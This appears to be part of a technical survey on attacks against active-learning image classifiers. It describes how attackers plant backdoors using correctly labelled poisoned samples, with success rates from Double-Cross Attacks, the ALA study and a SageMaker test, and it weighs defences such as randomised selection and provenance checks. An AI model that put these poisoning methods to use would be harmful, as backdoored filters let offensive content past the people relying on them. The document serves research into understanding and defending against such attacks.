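Even correctly labelled samples can do damage. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) tested an attacker who adds samples on the current boundary of a classifier trained on synthetic data. A learner that always chose the most uncertain sample picked the attacker's samples in every round, and after nine queries its boundary had tilted away from the best boundary. The classifier was less accurate, but only for the first 15 queries. Once the boundary was nearly right, extra samples close to it could help. An attacker who wants only to waste labels may therefore need to keep adding useless samples or exploit annotators' mistakes. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*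 (2019) describes an earlier attack that needs noisy labels for its samples.

### Planting a backdoor

A more serious attack uses the annotators' correct labels to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes the model predict a class the attacker has chosen. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) gives the example of a filter for offensive advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements with a faint pattern added. The learner selects them, annotators correctly label them acceptable, and the retrained filter associates the pattern with that label. The attacker can then get offensive advertisements through the filter by adding the pattern to them.

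The pattern must make the filter uncertain but be too faint for annotators to notice. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained a network to generate such patterns, using up to about 520,000 queries to the victim. If the victim returns scores, the training penalises a large probability margin. If it returns only labels, the training penalises correct predictions, on the assumption that misclassified images usually have low confidence.

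On ImageNet, the retrained classifier assigned more than 90% of the images with the pattern to the attacker's class, and its accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall. The attacker's images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. With label-only access, the average success rate was 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN.

The group also tested the attack on Amazon's SageMaker, a commercial service that selects images by probability margin and sends them to paid annotators. They attacked only their own model. All the images with the pattern met the default selection rule, and annotators gave 98.1% of them the label the attacker wanted, while labeling 99.1% of ordinary images correctly.

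A learner that ranks by DeepFool norm might be vulnerable to the same attack, because the label-only version doesn't use the margin and misclassified images tend to lie closer to the boundary. DFAL would also add a perturbed copy of each selected image, with the pattern still in it, so the pattern would enter the training set twice for each label.

### How much the selection helps the attacker

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared selection scores directly in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. Their attack, ALA, assumes full access to the model's weights. It takes uncertain images of the target class, makes many small changes to each, adds the backdoor pattern, and keeps the version with the highest entropy. The learner labelled 10% of the pool over ten rounds, and the attacker's images made up 0.5% of the pool. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results after 15 steps of this search.

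| How the learner selects | Attacker's images selected | Images with the pattern assigned to the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest probability margin | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

The attacker's images made up about 4.5% of the labelled set under entropy selection, nine times their share of the pool, compared with about 0.4% under random selection. Without the search, entropy selection picked only 29.1% of the attacker's images.

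Of these scores, the margin was the hardest to exploit, and its ranking is the closest to DeepFool's. That may be because the attacker maximised entropy, which increases as probability spreads over all the classes, while the margin depends only on the top two. An attacker who minimised the margin or the DeepFool norm instead might do better, so the table doesn't show that either score is safe.

Zhi and colleagues used the datasets' own labels instead of annotators. Their pattern is a sine wave with an amplitude of 50, so it changes pixels by up to a fifth of the brightness range on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They call it imperceptible, but an annotator might well notice it.

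The attack also failed when the attacker optimised images against a network with a different architecture, or just different starting weights, from the learner's. The learner selected those images no more often than it would by chance. Keeping the weights secret therefore blocks ALA, but not an attacker who can send the model hundreds of thousands of queries, as in *Double-Cross Attacks*.

### Protecting the selection

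The simplest defence is to make the selection less predictable. The 2019 review describes a learner that chooses at random among several selection criteria, so it picks the attacker's samples less often and loses less accuracy. Zhi and colleagues also suggest randomising or combining criteria, but they didn't test this.

Mixing random samples into each batch protects the labelling budget better than it prevents backdoors. If half of each batch is random, the attacker's samples can fill little more than the other half, so at least about half of the labels still go to ordinary data. But a backdoor needs far fewer samples than that. On ImageNet, less than 0.1% of the training data was enough. DFAL's random draw of candidates is also weak against backdoors, because if each round draws a fifth of the pool, a given sample has an 89% chance of becoming a candidate within ten rounds. The delay does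 help, since the boundary moves between rounds and the attacker's samples may no longer lie near it.

Requiring a varied batch would stop an attacker from filling it with near-identical images. It would be less effective against photographs of different objects that share only a faint pattern, because the features of those photographs may be as varied as those of ordinary images. Zhi and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt to diversity-based selection as well.

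Filtering out unusual samples conflicts with the purpose of active learning because, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out, these are often the new samples that the model needs to learn from. A filter could still catch crude attacks, such as images of random noise, which may also have small DeepFool norms. The researchers had more success with adversarial training, which lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 15% and 23% but also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

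In theory, a learner can get guarantees even when the attacker controls part of the pool. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes a learner that keeps all classifiers with at most a set number of mistakes on the labels so far, and queries a sample only if they disagree about it. Tracking all these classifiers isn't feasible for a deep network.

Provenance checks record where each sample came from, so they don't depend on recognising a poisoned image. A learner could accept samples only from known sources, or limit how many it labels from any one account, though the limit would be weaker against an attacker with many accounts. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) gives a reason to check samples before selection. People review unlabelled data less carefully than labelled data, and in the paper's experiments on models that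 train directly on unlabelled data, poisoning 0.1% of it was enough to manipulate the model. Human labelling doesn't make up for the less careful review, because the annotators in the SageMaker test labelled the attacker's images correctly, and the attack relied on those correct labels.
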